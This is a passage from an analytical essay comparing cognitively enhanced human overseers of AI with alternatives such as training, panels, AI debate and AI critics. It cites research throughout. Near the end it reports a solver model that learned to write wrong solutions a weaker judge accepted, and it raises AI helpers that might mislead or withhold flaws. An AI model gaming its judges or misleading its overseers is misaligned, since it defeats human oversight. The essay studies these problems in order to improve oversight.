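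Harris took Persson and Savulescu to be recommending that enhancement wait until people are more moral. They deny this, saying that society will need faster science to discover how to improve people's motives. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that Persson and Savulescu's original proposal does threaten to delay moral enhancement, which it calls urgent. Enhancing only a few overseers would avoid much of this dispute, because it would speed up science less than enhancing everyone. An employer could also reject candidates with a record of dishonesty. The remaining danger would come from the job's authority, since one dishonest approval might release a dangerous system.

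### "More capable but not wiser"

Benson-Tilsen presents a related argument in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, though he doesn't necessarily accept it. Enhancement would probably target IQ, because people can measure it. To the extent that wisdom is independent of IQ, enhanced people would become more capable without becoming wiser. He thinks capable but unwise people developing technology already threaten humanity's survival, so more of them would increase the danger.

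His hypothetical three-year-old with an adult's strength would do little harm if the child also had an adult's self-control. The danger comes from the mismatch between strength and self-control, and it would arise even if enhancement caused no value drift.

The comparison exaggerates the problem because an adult overseer already has an adult's self-control. A better comparison might be a careful driver who switches to a much faster car. Her habits were adequate for the old car, but small lapses would now do more damage. An ordinary overseer who wants to hide a system's flaw may only be able to leave it out of a report, while an enhanced one could design a set of tests that the system would pass.

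In the first part of the series, tsvibt responds to the objection that people need better values and judgement rather than more cleverness. He argues that judgement and wisdom are themselves difficult mental tasks, so more brainpower should help with them. He says that values also depend on understanding, and often build on the work of especially insightful people. For example, someone who had never understood how an AI system could harm people far away could hardly care about preventing it.

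The reply is convincing about judgement, because an overseer who can foresee more consequences has more chances to notice a morally important one. It is less convincing about self-control, because a person can foresee the harm and still take a bribe. Insight can also spread, so a few brilliant moral thinkers might improve everyone's values. That could make society better over generations, but it wouldn't make the thinkers themselves reliable, because they might not act on their own insights.

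### When approving an unsafe system pays

Suppose an overseer believes a system is unsafe but will receive a $50,000 bonus if she approves it. If anyone found out, she would lose $1 million in future earnings. With a 10% chance of discovery, her expected loss is $100,000, so she would refuse even if she were purely selfish.

Enhancement could change this calculation in either direction. If it helped her write a more plausible justification that cut the chance of discovery to 3%, her expected loss would be only $30,000, and she would profit from approving the system. But an enhanced overseer might also have a more valuable career. If she stood to lose $2 million, her expected loss would rise to $60,000, and she would again be better off being honest. She might also understand better than an ordinary overseer that a dangerous system could harm her and her family.

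The die experiments showed that most people aren't purely selfish, and the studies of students and employees allow a rough guess at how much enhancement would strengthen their reluctance to lie. Suppose that 16 of every 100 ordinary overseers would give in to a particular temptation to approve an unsafe system. If the correlation of −0.2 from schools applied and intelligence caused all of it, 15 more IQ points would reduce the number to about 12, and 30 more points would still leave about 8. If the near-zero correlation from workplaces applied instead, the number would stay at about 16.

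The hopeful estimate may also be too optimistic for the largest temptations. An overseer who owns shares in the company might make enough from one release never to need another job. Her future reputation would then matter little to her, much as future rounds mattered less to the students whose game was likely to end soon. If she also believed the release would do the world good, she might not think of her approval as dishonest.

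## Who would check the enhanced overseers

Some enhanced overseers might give in to a large enough temptation, so someone has to check them, and most of the people available would be less capable than they are. Enhancement can therefore seem to move the problem instead of solving it, since ordinary people who can't judge a more capable AI would have to judge more capable people.

### The chain from the public to the AI

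Invented figures make the objection more exact. Suppose that ordinary people overseeing an AI directly would hold it to account with probability 0.6. Enhanced overseers would do so with probability 0.9, and the public would hold the enhanced overseers to account with probability 0.8. The chance that both links hold is:

$$0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$$

That is higher than the 0.6 for direct oversight. But if the public's chance of holding the overseers to account fell to 0.6, the result would be 0.54, and direct oversight would be better. The two arrangements are equal when that chance is about 0.67.

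Multiplying the two figures assumes that overseers do their job only if the public makes them. Some would do it anyway. If half of enhanced overseers are honest without supervision, and the public catches and corrects 60% of the rest, then 80% do the job properly, which brings the chain back to 0.72. The chain would match direct oversight even if only one overseer in six were honest without supervision.

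The comparison also leaves out the need to check ordinary overseers, who have bonuses and shares too. If the public holds them to account with probability 0.9, direct oversight works with probability 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54, the same as for the enhanced overseers in the pessimistic case. With these figures, enhancement would make matters worse only if the probability of the public holding its overseers to account fell by more than a third.

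It might weaken that much if the enhancement were large, because whatever makes overseers better at judging the AI also makes them harder to judge. Another set of invented figures shows what could happen:

| IQ points added | Overseers hold the AI to account | Public holds the overseers to account | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 60 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
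| 100 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Here a moderate enhancement is best and a very large one is worse than none. Nobody knows the real figures, so the best size could be larger or smaller.

### Checks that fail together

The public has several ways to hold an overseer to account, and the chain of oversight depends on whether one can fail without the others failing too. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume roughly equal cognitive ability between those who govern and those they govern. Rost writes about a superintelligent AI with a limited role in government, but the argument is relevant to any authority whose cognitive ability far exceeds the public's.

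Central banks show how accountability works when the gap in understanding between an authority and the people checking it is smaller. They publish minutes, answer legislators' questions, and have leaders whom politicians can replace. If the minutes are vague, legislators can still ask questions, and their staff economists can tell them whether inflation is on target. Rost argues that these checks would fail together if the gap were radical, because each depends on someone being able to judge the authority's performance.

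Suppose the public has three checks on its enhanced overseers, each of which catches misconduct 40% of the time. If the checks are independent, all three miss it 22% of the time (0.6³), so the public catches 78%. If they always succeed and fail together, the public catches only 40%, and the chance that both links hold falls from 0.71 to 0.36.

The public would benefit from still being able to have enhanced overseers removed. Rost points out that there is no equivalent to replacing the staff when the authority isn't a person. An employer can dismiss an enhanced overseer, a court can jail her, and she can't copy herself onto a computer. But if only a dozen people can follow what the AI is doing, her employer may prefer to overlook her faults because she would be hard to replace.

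### Judging overseers by their record

People often trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow, because the experts have been right before. Rost takes this idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz and considers it the most promising route to legitimate authority for an AI. But people must be able to assess the record for themselves, which is easier for a central bank than for someone who oversees AI. People can judge a central bank by the inflation figures that statistics offices publish, but if an overseer approves a system and nothing goes wrong, she may have checked it well or been lucky.

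Suppose a careful overseer's approvals lead to a serious failure 0.5% of the time and a careless one's 2% of the time. After 20 approvals, the careful overseer has a 90% chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 67% chance. Someone who starts out thinking an overseer is equally likely to be careful or careless should be only 58% sure that she is careful after 20 clean approvals. After 100, they should be 82% sure, but few people will ever make 100 decisions about releasing a frontier model.

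An employer could learn faster by planting flaws, as in the accuracy tests described earlier. But someone has to devise flaws hard enough to challenge an enhanced overseer. Rost describes a regress of this kind, in which evaluators need good measures to assess an authority but lack the ability to judge whether the measures are good. An authority that understood the measures better than its evaluators could also learn to score well on them without doing the job.

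The public could check many of an enhanced overseer's objections but would have to take more of her approvals on trust. She can often prove that a model is dangerous by making it misbehave in front of ordinary witnesses, but she can't demonstrate in the same way that a model has no hidden flaw.

### Why people might trust enhanced humans more than AI

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for trusting enhanced people partly because they would share their brain architecture and emotions with everyone else. Another reason, given on the If Anyone Builds It site, is that the gap in ability would be modest. Enhanced people would need only enough ability to work out how to build a safe superintelligence, so they wouldn't have to stay sane while growing into minds millions of times larger.

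Enhanced people should be easier to understand because they share a brain architecture with everyone else. Rost distinguishes reasoning that is merely hidden from reasoning that no human mind could follow. A judge's 200-page opinion may be difficult, but a diligent reader can follow it because the judge has the same kind of brain. An enhanced overseer's report might similarly take an ordinary expert six months to check. That would be too slow for a release next week, but the overseer would know that the public could eventually catch her.

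Having the same brain architecture as everyone else doesn't guarantee that a person is kind, however. In the online discussion *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a commenter estimates that about 1% of people treat others purely as a means to their own ends, telling the truth when it benefits them and betraying people as soon as it doesn't.

Even kind people may want different things. In an essay quoted in the same discussion, Carlsmith describes the hope that most people would reach similar values if they reflected enough as a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". If the hypothesis is false, an enhanced person with enough power might create a future that most other people would hate.

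Another commenter replies that people already live among billions of others who don't share their values, and are mostly better off for it. Selfish people still trade with each other and obey the law, because they can seldom be sure of getting away with a crime. This argument is reassuring about a world with many slightly more capable people, but less so about an overseer who can decide alone whether to release a dangerous system. She doesn't need anyone else's cooperation and may have good reason to think she won't be caught.

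Yudkowsky and Soares offer reassurance about "modestly smarter humans", but the gap between enhanced overseers and the people checking them may be large. Someone a step or two beyond Einstein would be far beyond most people. The goal in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* is seven standard deviations above the average, a level that only about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. Only about 100 billion people have ever lived. An inspector with an IQ of 130 would be 75 points below such an overseer, which is roughly comparable to the gap between her and someone with an IQ of 55.

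With a gap that size, ordinary institutions might become less able to control enhanced people. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that society could struggle to punish them and to detect their mistakes and lies. Society's stock arguments about the danger of AI might also fail to convince people who could see their flaws. An honest mistake would probably be harder to catch than a lie, because a liar has something to hide and may leave records that contradict her, while a mistaken overseer will readily hand over all her notes.

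### Value drift

An overseer who was trustworthy when her employer chose her might not stay that way. Enhancement could change her motives by altering the brain circuits that produce them. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay about making people superintelligent with brain-computer interfaces, mentions an epileptic patient whose implanted electrode happened to stimulate an erotic circuit. The patient kept pressing the button that activated it until she neglected all her obligations.

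An employer would soon notice a change like that. The essay treats changes that leave a person fully competent, such as a loss of empathy for outsiders, as more worrying. An overseer who cared slightly less about strangers would still write excellent reports, but she might approve a system whose risks fell mainly on people in other countries.

Her values could also change because of what she came to believe. She might follow a long argument that none of her colleagues can follow and conclude that an AI system's interests matter more than the public's safety. She may be right, or may have made a mistake that nobody around her can find. Asking her before the enhancement whether she would endorse such a change might not settle whether it was value drift, because she wouldn't yet understand the argument.

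*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* is nevertheless hopeful about drift. It argues that people can observe and steer their own motives from the inside, whereas AI developers have little access to what happens inside a model. It expects people with greater intelligence and better introspection to keep their values more stable. The research on the bias blind spot casts doubt on this, because the more intelligent students in those experiments were no better at seeing their own biases. The essay also concedes that most people today don't try to keep their values steady, and that they do it badly when they have just gained power.

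Someone enhanced as an embryo has no earlier values to drift from, so the risk is that she grows up with values other people can't accept. Her parents and schools would influence those values more than any oversight body would.

Enhanced people would presumably still want status, and that could lead them astray even if their basic motives didn't change. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that natural selection was far more successful at making people seek prestige by the standards of their local culture than at making them want descendants. For an ordinary overseer, that culture includes auditors, journalists and colleagues at other companies who can tell good work from bad. But perhaps only 30 people in the world could appreciate an enhanced overseer's best work. If those 30 admire daring AI designs, she has a reason to approve them. Nobody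 has studied status-seeking among people that far ahead of everyone else, so this is a guess.

### Choosing the candidates

An employer that enhances adults can screen them first, while the interviewers are still their equals. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests looking for people with long careers spent helping others, a talent for introspection, involuntary signs of empathy, and friends and relatives who speak well of them. A commenter on the essay would add honesty and a record of keeping promises, especially when keeping them required sacrifice and the person expected no reward.

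The commenter values promises because kindness can go wrong as a person becomes more capable. Someone who cares about everyone's welfare, but has made no commitment to the people alive now, might decide that other beings would make better use of the world's resources. Promises are also useful for oversight because outsiders can check them. They may not understand why an overseer wants to skip a required test, but they can see that she promised not to.

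The essay's author agreed about promises but had no principled way to select people who would keep them, and could name only Yudkowsky as a good starting point. People also build their record of keeping promises in ordinary life, where breaking one might gain them a few thousand dollars rather than control over the most powerful technology in the world.

Screening can reduce the number of bad candidates without eliminating them. If 1% of people are purely transactional, a randomly chosen team of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one. If interviewers turn away 80% of such people and half of everyone else, the chance falls to about 8%. But power attracts people who want to use it, and if 5% of the applicants were transactional, the same screening would leave a 34% chance.

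Screening people before enhancement mostly suits the weaker methods, because the stronger ones are applied to embryos, which have no track record. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that parents who choose enhancement for their children might be unusually reckless or scornful of norms, or might want to recruit the children to a cause. An employer would have to assess the grown children despite being less able than they are. It would at least have evidence from their early childhood, when the adults around them were still more able and could tell when they were lying.

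A commenter on *New cause area* proposes a different safeguard, in which philanthropists would pay for cognitive enhancement only if the recipient also accepted moral enhancement. The commenter admits it isn't clear who should define moral improvement. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that no moral enhancement is available yet.

### Wide access and a small number of posts

Enhanced overseers could become dangerous as a group even if each had passed every test. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a danger separate from takeover by the AI. Overseers who decide which systems a company may run would have something close to that kind of control.

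*HIA and X-risk part 2* describes how this might happen without a conspiracy. The first people to gain a lot from enhancement might form a close community. They could start to take the same public positions and stop correcting each other, and the public might trust them too much. If they then argued that it was safe to build AGI, they could be wrong and still persuade people. Hostility toward enhanced people would give those who faced it another reason to stick together, and they might come to care less about everyone else.

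The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, which Rost applies to AI, implies that such a group would be a problem even if it behaved perfectly. Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does. On this view, the public would still need the power to overrule the overseers, however good their character.

Benson-Tilsen proposes wide access as the answer to concentrated power, arguing in the first part of the series that societies normally rely on a large moral majority to restrain the few who would do harm. If only a few people have a powerful technology, a minority with bad aims might capture it, or the people who have it might become corrupt. Giving it to everyone would make the majority better at restraining the rest.

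Only a few people can decide whether to release a given model, but enhancement could still be widely available. If one American birth in 1,000 involved strong enhancement, about 3,600 enhanced people would reach adulthood each year. A few dozen might become overseers, and some of the others could examine the overseers' work as journalists, auditors or lawyers. The public would no longer depend entirely on its own judgement, and an employer could dismiss an overseer knowing that others could do the job.

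The oversight posts would exist before there were critics able to check the people who held them. The first cohort would be small, and companies would want to hire its members immediately. Public reluctance could keep later cohorts small too, since *New cause area* puts opinion at roughly 30% for and 70% against using genetic technology to raise intelligence. Wide access would make overseers easier to check, but it would also supply more talent to AI developers, which could increase the amount of AI work that needs oversight.

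Some commenters doubt that enhanced people would treat others well, whether they were in the majority or the minority. One on *New cause area* fears that a country that adopted enhancement would look down on a neighbour that banned it, as groups that considered others genetically inferior have done throughout history. Benson-Tilsen replies that enhanced children would vary so much, and overlap so much with other children, that no clear line would separate the two. If he is right, there would be people at every level of ability between the public and the ablest overseers, which would make it easier to check the overseers and would help reduce prejudice.

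### What institutions could do

*AGI and Lock-in* observes that institutions today can delegate tasks only to humans, whose goals often differ from the institution's. Institutions manage these differences through pay, audits and the threat of dismissal, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect similar methods to work for a small group of enhanced people. For example, an employer could hold back most of an overseer's pay for ten years and cancel it if she had knowingly approved a flawed system, but this would work only if someone discovered what she had known.

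Term limits require less understanding of the overseer's work. In an emergency, the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator with full authority for up to six months, but only to preserve the existing constitution. Rost gives the traditional example of Cincinnatus, who took the post in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the institution worked because the dictator had only a limited advantage over everyone else, had ties to a community that expected him to step down, and would face consequences if he didn't. An enhanced overseer might have a greater advantage and weaker ties, but anyone could still tell when her term was over.

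An institution could also separate advice from authority. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a secret commercial formula for predicting reoffending, but not to let it determine a sentence. Rost thinks this division works as long as the judges can still form their own opinion. Similarly, enhanced overseers could stop a release by demonstrating a flaw, but only a board of unenhanced people could approve a release. A corrupt overseer could then keep quiet about a flaw but couldn't release a system by herself. If the board approved whatever she didn't object to, however, she would in effect be making the decision.

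### Checking each cohort with the one below

Enhancing people in small steps might keep even the ablest overseers accountable to the public. The first cohort would be ten IQ points above the public's ordinary inspectors and would answer to them. Each later cohort would be ten points above the previous one and would answer to it. The tenth cohort would be 100 points above the inspectors but only ten above the people checking it.

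Suppose that each step preserves people's values with probability 0.98. For example, 8% of steps might cause harmful drift, and the cohort below might catch and correct three quarters of it. The chance that the original values survive all ten steps is:

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

If the top cohort then holds the AI to account with probability 0.9, the plan works with probability 0.74, which is better than direct oversight at 0.6. If each step succeeded with probability 0.95 instead, the values would survive with probability 0.60 and the plan would work with probability 0.54. The plan beats direct oversight only if each step succeeds with probability at least 0.96. A successful first step would be weak evidence of that, since the step would probably succeed at 0.95 too.

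Splitting a large enhancement into small steps doesn't automatically make it safer. If each step's risk is proportional to its size, the total comes out about the same however finely anyone divides it. Small steps help if the risk grows faster than the size, as it would if people could spot drift across a small gap but not a large one. The table takes a ten-point step to have a 2% risk, and compares a risk that doubles when a step is twice as large with one that quadruples:

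| Route to 100 extra points | Values survive if the risk doubles | If the risk quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps of 20 points | 82% | 66% |
| 10 steps of 10 points | 82% | 82% |
| 20 steps of 5 points | 82% | 90% |

These calculations treat each step as a success or a failure, but values can also shift slightly. Each cohort would compare the next with itself, not with the public that began the process, so changes too small for anyone to object to could add up to a large one. The commenter who recommended kept promises suggests a partial remedy in which a much older version reports its concerns to an intermediate one that can still undo the change. In a team of overseers, the first cohort could review the fifth and take any doubts to the fourth. This would require the fifth to be honest with people well below its level and the fourth to be willing to act against its successors.

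The commenter was thinking partly of minds running on computers, where someone can keep the earlier version and restore it. An overseer can stop taking a pill, but nobody can undo a genetic enhancement made when she was an embryo, so an employer could only remove her from the post.

Genetic steps are also slow. If each cohort had to reach age 20 before anyone created the next, two steps would take 40 years and ten would take 200. Brain emulation could be much faster, because developers could alter a copy and test it in days, but Benson-Tilsen considers it the method most likely to distort a person's values.

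## Comparing enhancement with other ways to get better overseers

Employers who want better overseers can already choose people more carefully, train them, combine several people's judgements or give them AI help. The best evidence on choosing, training and teamwork comes from forecasting tournaments that the psychologists Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues began in 2011 with funding from a US intelligence research agency.

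### What made forecasters accurate

Volunteers estimated the probability of world events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. An overseer deciding whether a system is safe to release also has to predict from incomplete evidence. But the volunteers usually learned the answer within months, and nobody was trying to mislead them.

The researchers measured error with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened for each possible outcome. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.125. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

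Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training. The training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best forecasters, roughly the top 2%, into five elite teams. In the second year, forecasts made midway through a question had these average scores:

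| Forecasters | Brier score | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.39 | – |
| Alone, trained | 0.36 | 8% |
| In teams, untrained | 0.32 | 18% |
| In teams, trained | 0.28 | 28% |
| Elite teams | 0.19 | 51% |

To find out how much intelligence mattered, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, compared the accuracy of 743 forecasters with their scores on tests they had taken beforehand:

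| Characteristic | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Training | 0.17 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Frequency of updating forecasts | 0.49 |

These correlations understate the benefits of training and teams relative to intelligence. An extra standard deviation of intelligence (15 IQ points) went with 0.22 standard deviations more accuracy. When about half of a group is trained, the accuracy gap between the trained and untrained halves is about twice the correlation, or 0.34 standard deviations here. For teams, the gap is about 0.6. If raising IQ by 15 points increased accuracy by 0.22 standard deviations, an employer would have to raise it by about 23 points to match the training and 41 to match the teams.

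Those figures are probably too high. The forecasters were nearly as good at cognitive reflection as Massachusetts Institute of Technology students, and correlations tend to be weaker when everyone in a group is able. The intelligence tests were also short and imprecise. But even if intelligence mattered twice as much as the correlation suggests, joining a team would be worth about 20 IQ points, far more than the 3 or so that a stimulant might add.

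More intelligent forecasters did better partly because they updated their forecasts more often, which an employer could ask anyone to do. Intelligence also seemed to matter less with practice. The correlation between accuracy and scores on a pattern-recognition test fell from 0.22 for the first 50 questions to 0.10 for the last 50. Overseers who face a new kind of AI system every few months might benefit less from practice, so intelligence could remain more important for them.

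### Choosing people by their results

The best forecasters of the first year didn't slip back towards the average in the second, as they would have if their success had been only luck. The elite teams they formed had about a third less error than ordinary trained teams. Some of that success came from working with other excellent forecasters, so the difference doesn't measure the benefit of choosing good forecasters alone.

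Employers learn more by watching people work than by testing them. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasters' accuracy had a correlation of 0.31 with predictions based on intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness combined, and 0.54 with predictions based on how long people deliberated and how often they updated their forecasts. They also identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed. The two groups' accuracy differed by about half a standard deviation on average for the rest of the two years studied.

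An AI company could run a similar contest with planted flaws and hire the reviewers who found most of them. It could improve impartiality by rejecting applicants who own its shares, and honesty by checking how applicants behaved in earlier jobs. The contest would reveal little about honesty. The tournaments had the same limitation, because forecasters had no reason to misreport their opinions.

Choosing overseers by their track record fails when their record in the relevant work is too short, as it is for decisions to release frontier models. Employers also can't choose anyone better than the best person available, whereas enhancement might produce someone better.

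### Training, including training against persuasion

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training had lasting effects, improving forecasters' Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of four yearly tournaments. The training worked mainly by making forecasts less erratic. Teams also reduced one bias, a general tendency to expect too much change. The tournaments provide little evidence that training or teamwork would stop an overseer from favouring an employer's product.

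Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a way to train people to resist persuasion. In their tutorial, LLMimic, people spend about 15 minutes playing a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers and then choose the answers that earn the highest reward. As they play, they see how a model can learn to use emotional appeals and other persuasive techniques. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI.

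Each of the 274 participants then dealt with an AI that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money for no reason, or promoted certain hotels. The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. In the comparison group, 32% of those asked for money for no reason agreed to pay, and a 42% reduction in the odds would lower that to about 22%.

The result was only just statistically significant, and participants knew they wouldn't lose any money. Fan and colleagues also didn't test whether the effect lasts. The larger problem for oversight is that the tutorial seemed to make people resist legitimate requests too. It may have changed their threshold without raising their sensitivity. If so, an overseer trained this way would accept fewer false reassurances but also reject more sound work.

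Feedback on whether an adviser was right is more promising because it gives people a reason to trust one adviser and distrust another. It helped people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but nobody can provide it quickly for the hardest decisions about AI. There is also little reason to expect a short course to make a dishonest overseer honest, since even ethics professors behave much like their colleagues.

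### Combining judgements

Suppose three overseers each judge correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

The panel is right 78% of the time. For one unbiased overseer to do as well alone, her sensitivity would have to rise by half, from about 1.05 to 1.57. But if the three always make the same mistakes, the panel is right only 70% of the time and two of the salaries are wasted. The middle column below assumes that the judges reach the same verdict together in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest:

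| Panel | Independent errors | Half shared | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 judges, each right 70% of the time | 78% | 74% | 70% |
| 7 judges, each right 70% of the time | 87% | 79% | 70% |
| 3 enhanced judges, each right 80% of the time | 90% | 85% | 80% |

Three enhanced judges who always err together are barely better than three independent ordinary ones, and worse than seven.

Members of an enhanced cohort might well make the same mistakes. If they all took a drug that made their thinking less systematic, as stimulants seemed to do in the knapsack experiment, they could all miss the same kind of flaw. Children whose parents relied on the same genetic scores would share many variants, along with any unnoticed side effects. They would also be about the same age, and might have gone to the same few schools and learned about AI from the same teachers. An ordinary panel can include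 a 60-year-old statistician and a 25-year-old hacker. Still, people with similar genes and schooling disagree about many things, so the cohort wouldn't always make the same mistakes.

AI judges can make many of the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that in juries made up of one model from the Qwen3 family, the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. Mixing models from different families didn't make their errors independent. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every three-judge jury drawn from five leading small models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only slightly more often than the best single judge (89.55%), because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

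*SLMJury* gives a formula for how much a panel reduces random error. It implies that *K* judges whose errors have correlation *ρ* are worth this many independent ones:

$$K_{\text{effective}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.5, seven judges provide only as much information as 1.75 independent ones, and even a thousand provide less than two independent ones would. An employer therefore gains more by adding someone who thinks differently than by adding several people like those already on the panel.

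Combining people's judgements does little to correct a bias they all share. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing random error. If every reviewer is too lenient because they hope the model will pass, their average verdict will be too lenient as well. The remedy is to include reviewers who would gain from finding a flaw.

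A panel can also make oversight more honest. Suppose again that 16 of every 100 overseers would give in to a particular temptation. If three overseers decide independently, the chance that at least two give in is about 7%. The protection weakens if the overseers can agree to share the reward.

Discussion can make panel members' judgments less independent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read AI debates and then talked in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. The discussion left their accuracy almost unchanged, at 62%. Tournament teams, by contrast, had months to share information and instructions on how to criticise each other.

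Carro and colleagues also had seven AI judges deliberate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. If an enhanced cohort behaved like the copies, dissenters who had noticed a real flaw would be more likely to back down than dissenters who were mistaken.

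### AI debates and critiques

Debate, which Engels and colleagues tested with AI judges, gives each debater a reason to point out flaws the judge might miss. Carro and colleagues tried it with human judges, on claims about technologies few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Judges who read a debate improved from 41% correct to 58%. Others questioned a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one answer, and their accuracy hardly changed, from 51% to 49%.

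*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19. Among people who began with mainstream views, debate raised accuracy from 64% to 71%, while a single adviser lowered it from 63% to 56%.

Debate is therefore better than listening to one persuasive AI, but 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Employers could get more from debates by acting only on confident verdicts. When people were at least 85% confident, 75% of their verdicts were correct, though only 28% of verdicts were that confident. Debaters can also win by style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that devices such as jargon and extra length shifted people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them.

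Simpler kinds of help have done less to expose errors. In a study reported in *Confirmation bias*, people discussed hard questions with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Reading the AI's arguments for both possible answers before the discussion did not help them overall, but it did help when the AI was wrong, which is when an overseer matters most. In a second study, people checked an AI's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

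Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people an AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the AI's own. Their accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the AI had got right but by only 5 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. The help mostly brought people up to the AI's level without enabling them to catch its mistakes.

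Xu and colleagues also tried splitting questions into smaller parts and giving people the parts the AI was least sure of. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not help people detect deception. They suggest that the parts dealt with what a conversation was about rather than whether anyone in it was being deceptive.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to accept its answers and overlook evidence against them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when the automation was wrong, even though they had the information they needed.

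Better AI can make this harder to prevent. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that employers find it harder to motivate people to stay vigilant as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer $50 worth of effort and catches 84% of flaws. If one output in 20 is flawed, a bonus of about $1,200 for each flaw caught makes checking worthwhile. If one in 1,000 is flawed, the bonus has to be about $60,000. Deliberately planting flaws would be cheaper, because reviewers would then find flaws often enough to keep checking.

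Giving every member of a panel the same AI help can also undo the benefit of having a panel. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four reviewers rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial is weak evidence because it covered only one research paper, but four people who start from the same critique may be no more useful than one.

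Overseers may also lose the skills they need. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and gradually gets worse at noticing what a contract has left out. It recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without autopilot. The argument is plausible, but the piece doesn't measure how fast reviewers lose their skill.

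An experiment with programmers suggests that overseers need to preserve their ability to do the AI's job, and that familiarity with the AI is no substitute. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who supervised an AI coding agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. They fixed the defect in 28% of such tasks in the first round and 51% in the second. People who rated their own Python skills more highly did better, but those with more experience of using AI agents did not. Enhanced overseers would need practice too, though they might regain a lost skill faster.

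### Whether AI help is circular

An overseer who needs an AI helper to judge another AI has to decide whether to trust the helper. If she can't check the helper's work either, she is still relying on an AI she can't verify. This problem is worst when the helper is a copy of the system under review, because it may miss the same errors or have the same reasons to mislead her.

Rewarding the helper for finding faults makes the problem less circular. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its answers. When the judge worked alone, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When the researchers added a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was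 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the training used the real answers.

In early trials, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, which swayed the judge, until the researchers limited its word count. They could measure how well the judge was doing because the problems had known answers. Someone training a model on open-ended safety research would have no such answers and might mistake the critic's tricks for good criticism.

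An overseer has the least need to trust an AI critic when she can check its objections herself, just as the public could check many of the objections an enhanced overseer raised. If the critic names the one input in a million that makes a program fail, for example, she can run the program on that input. The critic could still withhold flaws, so her employer should test it with planted flaws and use critics from several developers. The employer could also keep every objection on file, which would make it riskier for a dishonest overseer to ignore one.

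This works less well for conceptual research that, as Carlsmith points out, people can test only by thinking about it. The overseer's ability limits which of a critic's objections she can follow, so enhancement could add most to AI help on such questions.

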